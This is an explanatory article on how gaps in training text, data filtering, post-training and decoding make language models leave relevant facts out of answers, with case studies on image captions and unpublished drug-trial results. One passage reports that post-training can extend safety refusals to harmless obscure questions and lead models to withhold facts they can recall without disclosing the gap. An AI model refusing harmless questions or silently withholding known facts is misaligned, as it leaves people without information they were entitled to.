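# How gaps and reticence in training corpora become systematic omissions in model answers

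## Where in the making of an answer something gets left out

A large language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the words so far. Assistants such as ChatGPT run on these models. The likelihoods come from an enormous collection of human writing, called the corpus. People leave out what seems obvious when they write, and they write far more about some events than others. An answer can therefore be true in every sentence and still lack something the reader needed. An omission is relevant, true information that an answer leaves out, whether or not the model holds it.

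Omissions in medical advice can harm patients. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 general language models and four clinical AI tools on real cases in which a physician had asked a specialist for advice. A panel of doctors had rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. Depending on the system, the advice carried a potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, in which the advice did not mention an appropriate action. Recommending nothing would have carried that potential in 37% of cases.

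### From an event to an answer

An omission can begin before any data is collected, when nobody writes about an event. Habit, editors and fear all influence what people write down, and researchers use the term reporting bias for the difference between how often something is true and how often people write it down. Developers then collect text, much of it from the web, and discard a good part of it. *OLMo* (2024), the report on a language model with openly published training data, lists the steps for its corpus: filtering for language, quality and content; removing duplicates; mixing sources; and tokenization, which cuts text into the words and word fragments (tokens) that a model handles. Such filters remove whole pages or passages regardless of the facts in them, so if the only page about a village festival is badly written, the corpus can lose the festival too. Removing duplicates has a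 balancing effect, because it reduces the share of text that many sites repeat, such as a press release copied by a hundred of them.

Pretraining comes next. In this first and largest training stage, the model learns to predict the next token across the whole corpus. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) puts this stage at 6 trillion tokens for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, a small open model. The developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes a further stage, midtraining, for which they selected 100 billion tokens to strengthen particular abilities.

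The result so far is a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training is all the later training that turns it into an assistant. For one version of Olmo 3, post-training used about 2.3 million example answers written by two other models, about 200,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer, and about 105,000 tasks with a reward for answers that pass a check. This is very little data compared with the 6 trillion tokens of earlier training, but it strongly influences how long an answer is, what comes first in it, and which topics the assistant declines.

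In the last step, decoding, the trained model assigns a probability to every possible next token and a decoding rule picks one. This repeats until the answer ends.

### A fact in one text out of twenty

During pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights, its internal numbers, to minimise cross-entropy. This is the average of −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and it doesn't measure whether the text is true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the task as density estimation, which means that the base model approximates the probability distribution of its training text. The optimal base model would match that distribution exactly, including its imbalances.

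Suppose a dam brought electricity to a region and its reservoir flooded a village. Of the texts about the dam, 90% mention the electricity, 5% mention the village and, for simplicity, none mention both and the remaining 5% mention neither. A model that reproduces these shares has an average loss of 0.39 (in natural logarithms) on the choice between them. A model that gives the electricity and the village 47.5% each looks fairer but has a loss of 0.86. Because training lowers the loss, it moves the weights away from even treatment.

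The village is also harder for a model to learn about in the first place. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain that the expected change a fact makes to the weights is proportional to its share of the corpus, so updates from more common material can overwrite a rare fact.

Fitting the corpus more closely does not fix this. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measure repetitiveness by collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are the same. For the dam, it is 0.9² + 0.05² + 0.05², or 0.815. They prove that a model's collision probability can differ from that of its target text by at most the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the amount by which the model's cross-entropy exceeds its minimum. As that excess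 shrinks to zero, the model's answers must become as one-sided as the corpus.

Greedy decoding always picks the most likely continuation, so every answer mentions the electricity instead of the village. Sampling picks continuations at random according to their probabilities. If those probabilities match the corpus, each answer has a 5% chance of mentioning the village, and the chance that at least one of ten answers mentions it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A user would need 45 answers for a 90% chance of seeing it mentioned.

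Common sampling settings make the village even less likely to appear. A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the likeliest tokens. If a single token decides which fact appears, a temperature of 0.6 lowers the village's chance to about 0.8% per answer and 8% over ten answers. Nucleus sampling keeps only the likeliest tokens whose combined probability reaches a set share. With the share at 90%, the electricity reaches it alone, so the village can't be chosen. Badhe and colleagues list this truncation among the ways correct but rare answers disappear.

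The toy example exaggerates the competition between the two facts, since a real answer runs to many sentences and can mention both. But it understates how much sampling leaves out, because an assistant's samples do not follow the corpus. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 outputs per prompt from successive training stages of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. The two fully post-trained assistants kept 38% and 34% of the base model's diversity, while models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning (training by reward) kept 93%. Some of the lost diversity was in wrong answers, and losing those does no harm. But when the researchers counted only correct outputs, 83% of the drop remained on a test of following instructions and 38% on a programming test.

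According to *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), diversity falls as model size increases among post-trained models, but not among base models. Still, post-training does not have to reduce diversity. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four assistant models, training them further on people's answers to three social surveys. With enough examples, the models' answers became about as varied as the respondents'.

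In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) asked leading models ten times for a proof that there are infinitely many primes. Every sample was Euclid's proof, although mathematicians have at least 200. Over 100 samples about "a famous physicist", the models named about 6% of the people on Wikipedia's list, most often Einstein. Pressing the models for alternatives produced more variety, but a substantial gap remained. These samples cannot show how much of the narrowness comes from the prevalence of Euclid and Einstein in the training corpus and how much comes from post-training.

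### Four kinds of omission

An omission neither shows readers that something is missing, as a refusal does, nor gives them a claim to check, as a false statement does. The same omission about the dam can have four different causes.

An answer may leave out a fact because nobody ever wrote it down. Suppose an engineer moved a dam forty metres upstream and died without telling anyone why. No training text contains the reason, so a model could at best guess it from other things, and rewording the question won't help. If asked directly, the model should say it doesn't know rather than confidently give a reason, which would be a false statement even if it sounded like good engineering.

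The fact may be in the training data but rare. Two local newspapers printed the name of the flooded village, which makes the name a long-tail fact, one that only a few documents mention. Such rarity can lead to omission or error. A general account of the dam leaves out the village's name, while a direct question may produce the name of some better-known place. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Neither the omission nor the error comes from a rule against the topic, as a refusal would.

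The fact may be encoded but not recalled. A fact is encoded if the model can reproduce it when given text like the text it learned the fact from. Such a model can complete the opening lines of the newspaper story with the village's name, but fails when asked plainly which village the reservoir flooded. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), a study of 13 models, found that the strongest encoded 95–98% of the facts in its benchmark, yet failures of recall were still common. If the model answers "I don't know", this looks like a refusal, but the model has failed to recall the fact, and a different prompt may work. If it gives a wrong name instead, it makes a false statement even though its weights contain the right name.

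The model may also be able to recall a fact but withhold it. For example, it may name the village when asked directly, or under one set of instructions, but leave it out of a history of the dam. "Withhold" here describes the behaviour and implies no motive. The most obvious possible cause is post-training, which Badhe and colleagues say can favour hedged, generic answers and extend safety refusals to obscure but harmless questions. This kind of omission is the closest to a refusal, but a refusal openly declines to answer, while an answer that withholds a fact reads fluently and doesn't disclose that anything is missing. If the answer also says that the valley was empty, it makes a false statement as well as omitting a fact.

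From the finished answer alone nobody can tell these apart. The distinction shows up only under further tests:

| Kind of omission | Is it in the corpus? | Does the model complete the source text? | Does the model answer a direct question? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never written | No | No source text exists | Only by inference or luck |
| Written but rare | In a few documents | Unreliably | Unreliably |
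| Encoded but not recalled | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recallable but withheld | Yes | Yes | Yes, under some conditions |

The borders are soft. A rare fact can be weakly encoded, and post-training can then suppress what little remains.

### Scoring what is absent

Most tests of factual quality split an answer into claims, check each against sources, and report precision, the share of claims that hold up. Five true sentences about the dam's turbines score 100% whether or not the answer mentions the village, and deleting a doubtful sentence can only help the score. Short-answer tests also miss omissions when a question has several verified answers. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a closed-book test (one without documents or search), the three strongest models gave no verified answer on under 3% of questions, but the best open-weight model (one with downloadable weights) gave every verified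 answer on only 52%.

Research has also paid more attention to false statements than to omissions. In *Dont ignore omissions!* (February 2026), Reiter reported a quick search of the papers at ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. "Hallucination", the usual word for a model's false statements, got 96 hits and "omission" got none. At EMNLP 2025, another large conference, the count was 64 to 1. A keyword search misses work that uses other terms, such as recall, coverage or comprehensiveness, so the counts overstate the neglect.

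*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that counts gaps and errors separately. It has 1,813 questions about photographs of everyday things, with about 15 checks per question, and a second language model marks each check as met, partly met, missing or contradicted. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 14 models, missed 29.2% of the checks and contradicted 4.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 contradicted only 2.6% but missed 38.6%, so it would rank above Gemini if only contradictions counted, but ranks below it on the full score. Some of the misses reflect trouble recognizing the object more than a lack of knowledge about it, since Gemini's overall score rose from 58.7% to 73.7% when the question named the object.

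Scoring completeness requires a reference list of what a full answer should contain. Reiter points to an early version, the 2004 Pyramid method for judging summaries, and notes that in most tasks someone who knows the field has to say which content matters. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025) automates the job by extracting atomic facts, short statements that each make one claim, from a set of source texts. "George Orwell wrote *Animal Farm* and *1984*" contains two such facts. The score is the share of relevant facts that the answer covers, so an answer with six of eight gets 0.75.

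One study tried three ways to find facts that are in the sources but missing from the answer. The first extracts atomic facts from both and tests, pair by pair, whether the answer implies each source fact. The second turns the texts into questions and compares the replies supported by the sources with those supported by the answer. The third, and simplest, gives the sources and the answer to a language model and asks what is missing. In a hand check of 50 samples, the pairwise method was fully correct on 48%, the question method on 66% and the simple request on 88%, though the simple request's results depended more on which model was used as the judge.

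Dejl and colleagues then gave open-weight models 500 questions from a Reddit forum, with three source texts in the prompt and an instruction to be comprehensive. The top model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 0.71 by the question method and 0.83 by the simple request, so its answers lacked 29% or 17% of the relevant facts, depending on the method. Because the sources were in the prompt, rarity in the training corpus is a poor explanation for these gaps.

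A plain count also gives the flooded village and the paint in the control room equal weight. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All claims are equal, but some claims are more equal than others*, found that existing factuality scores tend to be insensitive to missing key information. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, therefore have a judge rate each reference fact for relevance and salience, then weight the score by those ratings. They find that models cover highly important facts better than they cover the full set. They also conclude that models do better on precision than on recall (here, the share of reference facts covered), but this is less well supported, because three of the six models had higher recall than precision on one of the three question sets. Chen and colleagues address questions where no single item is compulsory. If seven dishes would be valid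 examples, their checklist requires any two and gives extra credit for more.

Where no list exists, testers can compare answers with one another. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, collected 1.7 million responses from 27 models on 155 topics, split them into 70 million claims and grouped claims with the same meaning. Their measure is exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is each group's share of the claims. It gives the equivalent number of equally common claims, so the dam texts, with shares of 90%, 5% and 5%, score about 1.5. Newer models mostly scored higher than older ones, but every system scored below a baseline of web pages from a Google search. Such a comparison shows what one source includes and another leaves out, but not whether the missing claim is true or worth having.

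Judge models are worse at detecting omissions than additions or alterations. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed single facts from clinical notes and asked judge models to score each incomplete note and its original. Across eight judge designs, the incomplete note got the lower score in 50–63% of pairs, where 50% is chance. When the researchers added or altered something instead, the changed note got the lower score in 79–94% of pairs. Having the judge first list the facts in the consultation transcript and then check the note for each one helps, but the better of two such methods still caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions.

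The reference list can also be incomplete. Fox and colleagues checked 98 notes that clinicians had written for two public collections, the kind of text that testers use as an answer key. Every note differed materially from its transcript, and in the larger collection missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies. A list can also contain too much. Dejl and colleagues warn that if the sources include misinformation, an answer loses points for leaving it out.

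Checking an answer against sources cannot fix omissions in the sources themselves. A checklist compiled from text cannot contain what nobody wrote down, so an account of the dam that lacks the engineer's unrecorded reason scores as complete. To measure that gap, a tester needs evidence from outside the text, such as a photograph that shows what its caption leaves out, or a register of the studies that researchers began, including any they never published.

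## Image captions and what people do not bother to write

A photograph of a dam may show three open gates with the powerhouse to their left. The visitor who posts it online will probably caption it "day out at the dam".

The habits behind such captions are a subject of pragmatics, the study of how context shapes what people say and what others take them to mean. In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice set out several maxims that people tacitly follow in conversation. One of them, the maxim of quantity, is to give as much information as the listener needs and no more. So people call a yellow banana "a banana" and a green one "a green banana", and listeners fill in the yellow from experience, which a model trained only on text does not have.

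Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, showed how badly web text can mislead a program that treats frequent mention as a sign of what is normal. In about a trillion words of it, "murdered" occurred 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times. The United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006, yet the text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often. Grice's maxims don't fully explain the difference in crash mentions, because people also write about whatever interests them, just as journals prefer positive results (publication bias).

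### Four kinds of information that captions lack

In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) used these ideas to predict that information about position, number, negation and time would be missing from the captions used to train vision-language models, which take images as well as text.

Most people write "a cat and a dog" because "a cat left of a dog" makes the cat oddly prominent and leaves it unclear whose left is meant. Counting six cats takes effort, and "six cats" tells most readers little more than "a group of cats". Nobody writes "there are no parrots" under a picture of a cat and a dog. If a boy is throwing a ball, the fact that it will come down is too obvious to mention, and the writer may not know what else happened before or after that moment. Any of these details could be worth including for a reader with a question in mind, but caption writers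 seldom know who will read the caption or why.

To test the predictions, the researchers searched four collections for keywords such as "left of", "under", "two" to "ten", "not", "before" and "after". Many hits were irrelevant ("jeans under $25"), so they checked 100 per category in each collection by hand and scaled the counts down accordingly. The table gives the estimated percentage of texts that really contain each kind of information.

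| Collection | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAION-2B (image descriptions from web pages) | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| COCO (captions by paid workers) | 3.7 | 10.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Training data of LLaVA-1.5 (partly written by GPT-4) | 4.7 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Training data of Molmo (includes long spoken descriptions) | 2.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

For comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION captions. The short keyword list omits words like "behind" and "without", so the true shares are probably somewhat higher. Even 0.1% of two billion captions is about two million, which sounds like plenty to learn from.

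The way some of these models learn is part of the problem. A contrastive model such as CLIP learns to match each image in a batch to its own caption. If only one picture in the batch shows a cat and a dog, the model can match it using the two nouns and ignore "left of". Kamath and colleagues point out that captions tend to mention such details only after the most salient content, so even the captions that include them do little to train the model to use them.

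### How the models score

The researchers then tested contrastive models, which score how well a caption fits an image, and generative models, which write an answer. In the position test, the model chooses between "on", "under", "left of" and "right of" for 412 photographs, each of two household objects. In the number test, it counts the objects in 507 images, each containing two to ten. In the negation test, it is given an image of an object and four captions of the form "a photo of a cup that is not red", only one of which is true. In the time test, it decides whether a picture shows the moment before or after an event. Scores are the percentage of correct answers.

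| Model | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenCLIP, small (ViT-B/32) | 30.6 | 43.4 | 11.5 | 58.5 |
| OpenCLIP, large (ViT-H/14) | 26.0 | 60.0 | 13.2 | 59.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 61.7 | 48.9 | 28.4 | 74.5 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6 | 83.8 | 41.3 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 98.3 | 85.8 | 56.1 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 90.9 | 22.2 | 95.0 |
| o1 | 97.6 | 88.2 | 64.7 | 97.0 |
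| Random choice | 25.0 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| People | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on LAION, does worse than chance on negation because it ignores the word "not". For a picture of a red cup, it scores "not red" higher than "not blue" because "red" matches the picture. It does best on counting, which is the most common of the four skills tested in LAION, but the images for that test also came from LAION, which may have helped. Molmo counts far better than LLaVA, and its training data contain far more examples of counting.

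These are correlations across models that differ in many ways besides their captions. The tests also measure wrong answers rather than omissions, and whether a model can count doesn't determine whether it mentions a number. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about the leading systems of late 2026.

### More data, larger models, more languages

Collecting more captions does little to make up for what people leave out of them. Kamath and colleagues compared 32 OpenCLIP models of different sizes, trained on 80 million, 400 million or 2 billion captioned images. Errors on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, fell steeply as models and data grew, but errors on position and time did not fall. The error rate on negation barely moved from about 87%. Counting improved, but by extrapolation it would take several orders of magnitude more computation to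 reach human level.

The paper's title goes further than this evidence. The scaling test covers one family of contrastive models, and the researchers note that such trends can break at much larger scales. Their tests of generative models also include a counterexample. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters raised LLaVA-1.5's position score from 37.6% to 61.7%, though it did little for number or time and lowered the score on negation. Qwen2-VL nearly solved the position test, but its developers have not published all of its training data, so outsiders can't tell whether it learned from the quantity of data or from examples collected on purpose. The scaling test does support the view that more captions of the same kind are a poor remedy, because people's habits stay the same and so the shares in the first table do too.

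Adding captions translated into English from other languages did not help either. The small OpenCLIP model fell from 43.4% to 23.3% on number and from 58.5% to 51.5% on time, and gained slightly on negation. The researchers conclude that speakers of all languages omit these things. That is plausible, but they inferred it from one model's scores and did not count the keywords in the translated captions.

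### Asking caption writers for more

The most direct evidence that habit causes the gaps comes from an experiment in which people described the same 100 COCO photographs under four sets of instructions. Three sets came from existing projects. COCO's asked for none of the four kinds of information, while those from LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo (part of Molmo's data) asked for counts and positions. The researchers wrote the fourth set, which asked for all four kinds. The table gives the number of captions, out of 100, that contained each kind of information.

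| Kind of information | COCO's instructions | LLaVA-1.5's | PixMo's | All four requested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Number | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Negation | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Time | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

The pictures were the same, so the jumps from 2 to 52 for negation and from 2 to 44 for time must come from the request. People could see these things and put them into words, but did not think them worth writing. The rise from 8 to 14 for position is small enough to be chance.

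Longer captions supply only some of the missing information. When writers had to produce at least 50 words under COCO's instructions, half of 50 captions included a number and a fifth included a position, about double the earlier rates, but none included negation or time. Asking for one kind of information also does not reliably bring in another. Requests for counts and positions, for example, produced almost nothing about time. To repair a corpus with such requests, its developers must first work out what is missing, then ask for it explicitly and pay people to look at the pictures again, because filtering the old captions cannot recover information they don't contain.

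Having a model write the new captions is cheaper, but it can reproduce the gap. GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA-1.5's training text and was instructed to include counts and positions. Number words appeared in 12.4% of the texts, but the hand check found that only 6.0% contained a real count that matched the picture. Many of the others were wrong.

Training a model from scratch on better captions was too expensive for Kamath and colleagues, so they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 13B on about 26,000 examples. Of these, 39% involved counting, the same share as in the captions people wrote under their instructions. The model's counting score rose from about 49% to 54.4%. Fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary LLaVA data, with 6.9% counting, raised it to 50.7%. The gain is modest, and the added examples came from an existing set of counting questions, so nobody has yet tested whether captions written under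 new instructions produce a better model.

A developer can also keep the old captions and model the omissions. Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015), in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, trained an image classifier that estimates separately whether something is visible and whether a person would mention it. For the word "yellow", the chance of a mention is

P(mentioned) = P(mentioned | visible) × P(visible) + P(mentioned | not visible) × P(not visible).

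For a photograph of yellow bananas, the classifier can put the probability that yellow is visible near 1 and the probability that a caption mentions it, given that it is visible, near 0. It then correctly predicts that the caption will leave out "yellow" without learning that the bananas aren't yellow. Separating the two probabilities raised average precision in predicting caption words from 34.0% to 36.3%. The method works only for things that people mention at least sometimes, because otherwise the classifier has no examples to learn from.

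### Inferring the unsaid from other text

Gordon and Van Durme noticed that text can imply common knowledge without stating it. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. A model that combines enough such hints might be able to infer obvious facts that nobody states.

Early language models only partly corrected for what people leave unwritten. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) compared the probabilities that BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 assigned to human actions with how often people do them. The models were more accurate than raw word counts for blinking and eating, but they exaggerated rare events such as dying. Overall they were less accurate than the counts, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real frequencies of 3.08 to 3.77, against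 2.94 for the counts. Given a story in which a man turns on a faucet, GPT-2 continued it with running water in one sample and sprayed blood in another.

In Google's collection of digitized books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana", according to *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021). The paper compared the predictions of text-only models with people's judgments of how often 521 kinds of object come in each of 11 colours. For objects with one typical colour, the models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.63 with word counts and only 0.40 with human judgment. CLIP, which was trained on images, did better than the text-only models in a related test. A similar effect appears in blind people, whose beliefs about the colours of animals are consistent with the inadequate information in what sighted people say, according to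 *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022).

Larger models did better. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested GPT-3 and PaLM on the same objects, with five worked examples in the prompt. On objects with one typical colour, the largest versions scored 82.3% and 80.8%, while choosing the colour that most often precedes the object's name in books scores 43.9%. PaLM scored only 53.0% without the examples, so a plain question did not reveal everything it had learned about colour. The models may have inferred the colours, or they may have memorised longer passages that state them, which counts of two- and three-word phrases would miss. Either way, the gap that Paik and colleagues found was not a permanent limit of learning from text.

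There is also a theoretical argument that silence carries information. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, as "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that if writers follow Grice's principles, a perfect model of their text contains these relations. The test for whether x entails y is

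score = [log p(x, then y) − log p(x, then end)] − [log p(y, then y) − log p(y, then end)],

where "end" means that the text stops. If x entails y, adding y after x is as redundant as saying y twice, so the two brackets match and the score is about zero.

Real writers state the obvious more often than the theory allows, so models see more such statements in training. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, found that the score detects entailment better than chance in real models, but mostly with the sign reversed, because entailed sentences tend to be more likely to come next, not less. People repeat themselves for emphasis and spell out conclusions. In a sample of Wikipedia text, 0.24% of sentences were entailed by the five before them, and in news articles 1.88% were. Strictly Gricean writers would produce under 0.005%.

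Text other than captions can help models with images. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained 16 small language models, each on one kind of text, and then adapted them to take images. The models that did best on tests that include counting and spatial relations had trained on code, mathematics or academic writing, or on text rich in visual description, such as writing about food. This weakens the claim that captions are the bottleneck for reasoning, although perception depended more on the image-processing component and the image data used in adaptation.

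But inference of this kind supplies what is typical. A model can infer that bananas are yellow, but not how many gates were open on the day the visitor took the photograph. Such inference can also override what a picture plainly shows. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models of that year on images of familiar things with a small change, such as a bird with three legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes. The models had answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. On the altered ones they counted correctly 17% of the time, and 76% of their answers were the usual number. Adding the subject's name to the picture, such as "Adidas", lowered accuracy by another two to six percentage points.

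## Null results that never reach the published record

Scientists often leave out results that disappointed them. Because of publication bias, a null result, where a study finds no clear effect, is less likely to reach a journal than a positive one. This bias is hard to measure because an unpublished study leaves no article to count.

Medicines are an exception, because a company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register its trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), name in advance the outcome that will decide each one, and hand over the raw data afterwards. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials, covering 12 antidepressants and 12,564 patients, with the journal articles about the same trials.

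The FDA judged 38 trials positive, meaning the drug beat placebo on the outcome chosen in advance. It judged 24 negative and the other 12 questionable, for example because only secondary outcomes favoured the drug.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
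| Negative | 24 | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

Someone who read only the journals would count 48 successes in 51 trials, or 94%, while the success rate in the FDA's files is 51%. This reader would also overestimate how much the drugs help. This is usually measured by effect size, the difference between the average results on drug and placebo divided by the spread among patients. The effect size was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, an inflation of 32%, and the published effect was larger for all 12 drugs. The drugs still beat placebo on average in the FDA's data.

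Missing trials explain only part of the inflation. The trials that reached a journal have an effect size of 0.37 in the FDA's figures. The remaining rise to 0.41 comes from how the articles reported their trials. In 11 articles, the outcome chosen in advance had failed, and the authors presented a more favourable result as the main one. Nine of the 11 articles did not mention the failed outcome.

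Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld the missing results or journals had rejected them. For eight of the drugs, they worked from paper copies of the FDA's reviews, which colleagues had obtained through freedom of information requests. A language model could hardly have learned those results until somebody wrote about them online.

The published record has since improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. All 15 positive trials were published with conclusions that matched the FDA's, as were 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%, up from 11% for the older drugs). The effect size was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's data, an inflation of 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs.

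### An estimate of the gap

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, argues that "AI scientists", systems that search the literature, propose hypotheses, run experiments and write papers, will inherit publication bias and make it worse. The paper measures the bias by a "null result gap":

gap = P(the literature presents a hypothesis as successful | it is published) − P(the hypothesis is true or replicates | it is published).

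For psychology, Chauhan subtracts the share of 100 studies that one project managed to replicate (about 36%) from the share of hypotheses that the literature presents as successful (about 92%), which gives a gap of 0.56. For drug discovery, Chauhan starts from an attempt to reproduce 53 landmark studies, which succeeded for 11 of them (21%), and puts the gap at about 0.60. That would fit a literature with about 81% apparent successes, but the paper doesn't include this figure. For cancer biology, Chauhan bases a gap of about 0.35 on a later replication project with mixed results, again without showing a subtraction. The 53 landmark studies were also laboratory research on cancer, so two of the three estimates partly describe the same field.

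Chauhan presents these as order-of-magnitude figures. They describe the literature, and nobody obtained them by asking a model anything.

Despite its name, the gap also leaves out unpublished null results, because both probabilities cover only published hypotheses. In the antidepressant trials, journals presented 94% of the 51 published trials as positive, while the FDA judged 37 of them (73%) positive. If each trial counts as one hypothesis and the FDA's verdict as the truth, the gap is about 0.22. But the FDA judged only 51% of all 74 trials positive, a difference of 0.43 from the journals' 94%, so the formula misses about half of the distortion.

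The paper's second number is an amplification factor. It multiplies three values, one for each stage at which an AI scientist could favour positive evidence:

1.4 (retrieval) × 1.3 (generation) × 1.2 (evaluation) ≈ 2.18.

In this account, a search for a hypothesis tends to return articles that support it, a model then presents the mixed evidence as a consistent story, and an automated judge rewards the confident result. Chauhan chose rounded values for these effects, guided by related findings, and did not measure any of them in a working system. The retrieval value, for example, is based partly on a study in which strong results were 40 percentage points more likely than null ones to be published, but that difference is publication bias, which the gap is already supposed to capture.

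With more cautious values of 1.2, 1.15 and 1.1, the factor falls to 1.52. It can't fall below 1, because the definition requires every value to be at least 1. The formula assumes that these systems amplify the bias, so it can't test whether they do.

### Asking models which treatments work

*MedREQAL* (Vladika, Schneider and Matthes, 2024) tested models on medical questions whose answer can be that the evidence is weak or missing. Each question came from one of 2,786 Cochrane Collaboration reviews, in which volunteer experts pool the studies on a medical topic under strict rules. One question was whether listening to music improves sleep in adults with insomnia. Six models answered closed-book, choosing whether the evidence supports the treatment, refutes it or is insufficient. The table shows how often four of them gave each verdict.

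| Model | Supported | Refuted | Not enough evidence | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 1,835 | 5 | 946 | 41% |
| Mixtral | 753 | 3 | 2,030 | 62% |
| MedAlpaca | 1,010 | 43 | 1,733 | 55% |
| PMC-LLaMA | 1,417 | 682 | 687 | 32% |
| Cochrane reviews | 543 | 186 | 2,057 | |

GPT-4 endorsed treatments more than three times as often as the reviews did and almost never said that one doesn't work. One review found it unclear whether programmes to improve the way doctors combine medicines bring clinically significant benefits, but GPT-4 answered that various studies had shown such benefits. Answering "not enough evidence" to every question would have been right 74% of the time, more often than any of the six models.

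Publication bias would produce this pattern, but so would a general tendency to say yes, since the questions ask whether a treatment works. PMC-LLaMA's results don't fit the publication bias explanation well. It had extra training on biomedical research articles and gave by far the most "refuted" verdicts, though most of its answers were wrong. GPT-3.5 assigned the answer key's verdicts from the reviews' conclusions, and 92% of the labels were correct in a hand check of 100 questions. The most common error was to mark a refuted treatment as lacking evidence, so the true number of refuted treatments is probably above 186.

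A cleaner test would use the outcomes of individual trials. In *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, Lee (2026) proposes giving models the starting information on 200 to 500 completed trials, asking how likely each was to succeed, and checking whether the estimates for the failed trials are too high. Lee expects they will be, but has not run the experiment.

In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) had four current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, estimate the chance that each of 675 large cancer trials would run to completion. The models' average estimates ranged from 66% to 71%, slightly below the 75% of trials that did. Their recall erred in the same direction, as between 30% and 53% of the trials that a model recalled as stopped early had in fact finished.

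This is evidence against the idea that models always predict a trial will go well. It is weaker evidence on whether they overrate the drugs, because a trial can run to the end and find no benefit. Only 16% of the stopped trials in Fezzi's wider sample were reported as stopped for lack of efficacy. The sample also contains only trials with posted results, so it excludes any whose results never became public.

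The audit also found two pitfalls in running Lee's version. First, a registry entry lists how many patients a trial enrolled, and for stopped trials the median was 47% of the planned number, so a model can infer the outcome from the entry. Second, the models could identify many of the trials from memory. Given a design without its title or registry number, they returned the exact eight-digit number for 43% to 69% of the trials. Fezzi therefore collected 136 further trials whose status became final after GPT-5.5's training data ended. Claude ranked a completed trial above a stopped one 90% of the time on the original trials and 72% of the time on the new ones, compared with 50% expected by chance.

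### Forecasting experiments on people

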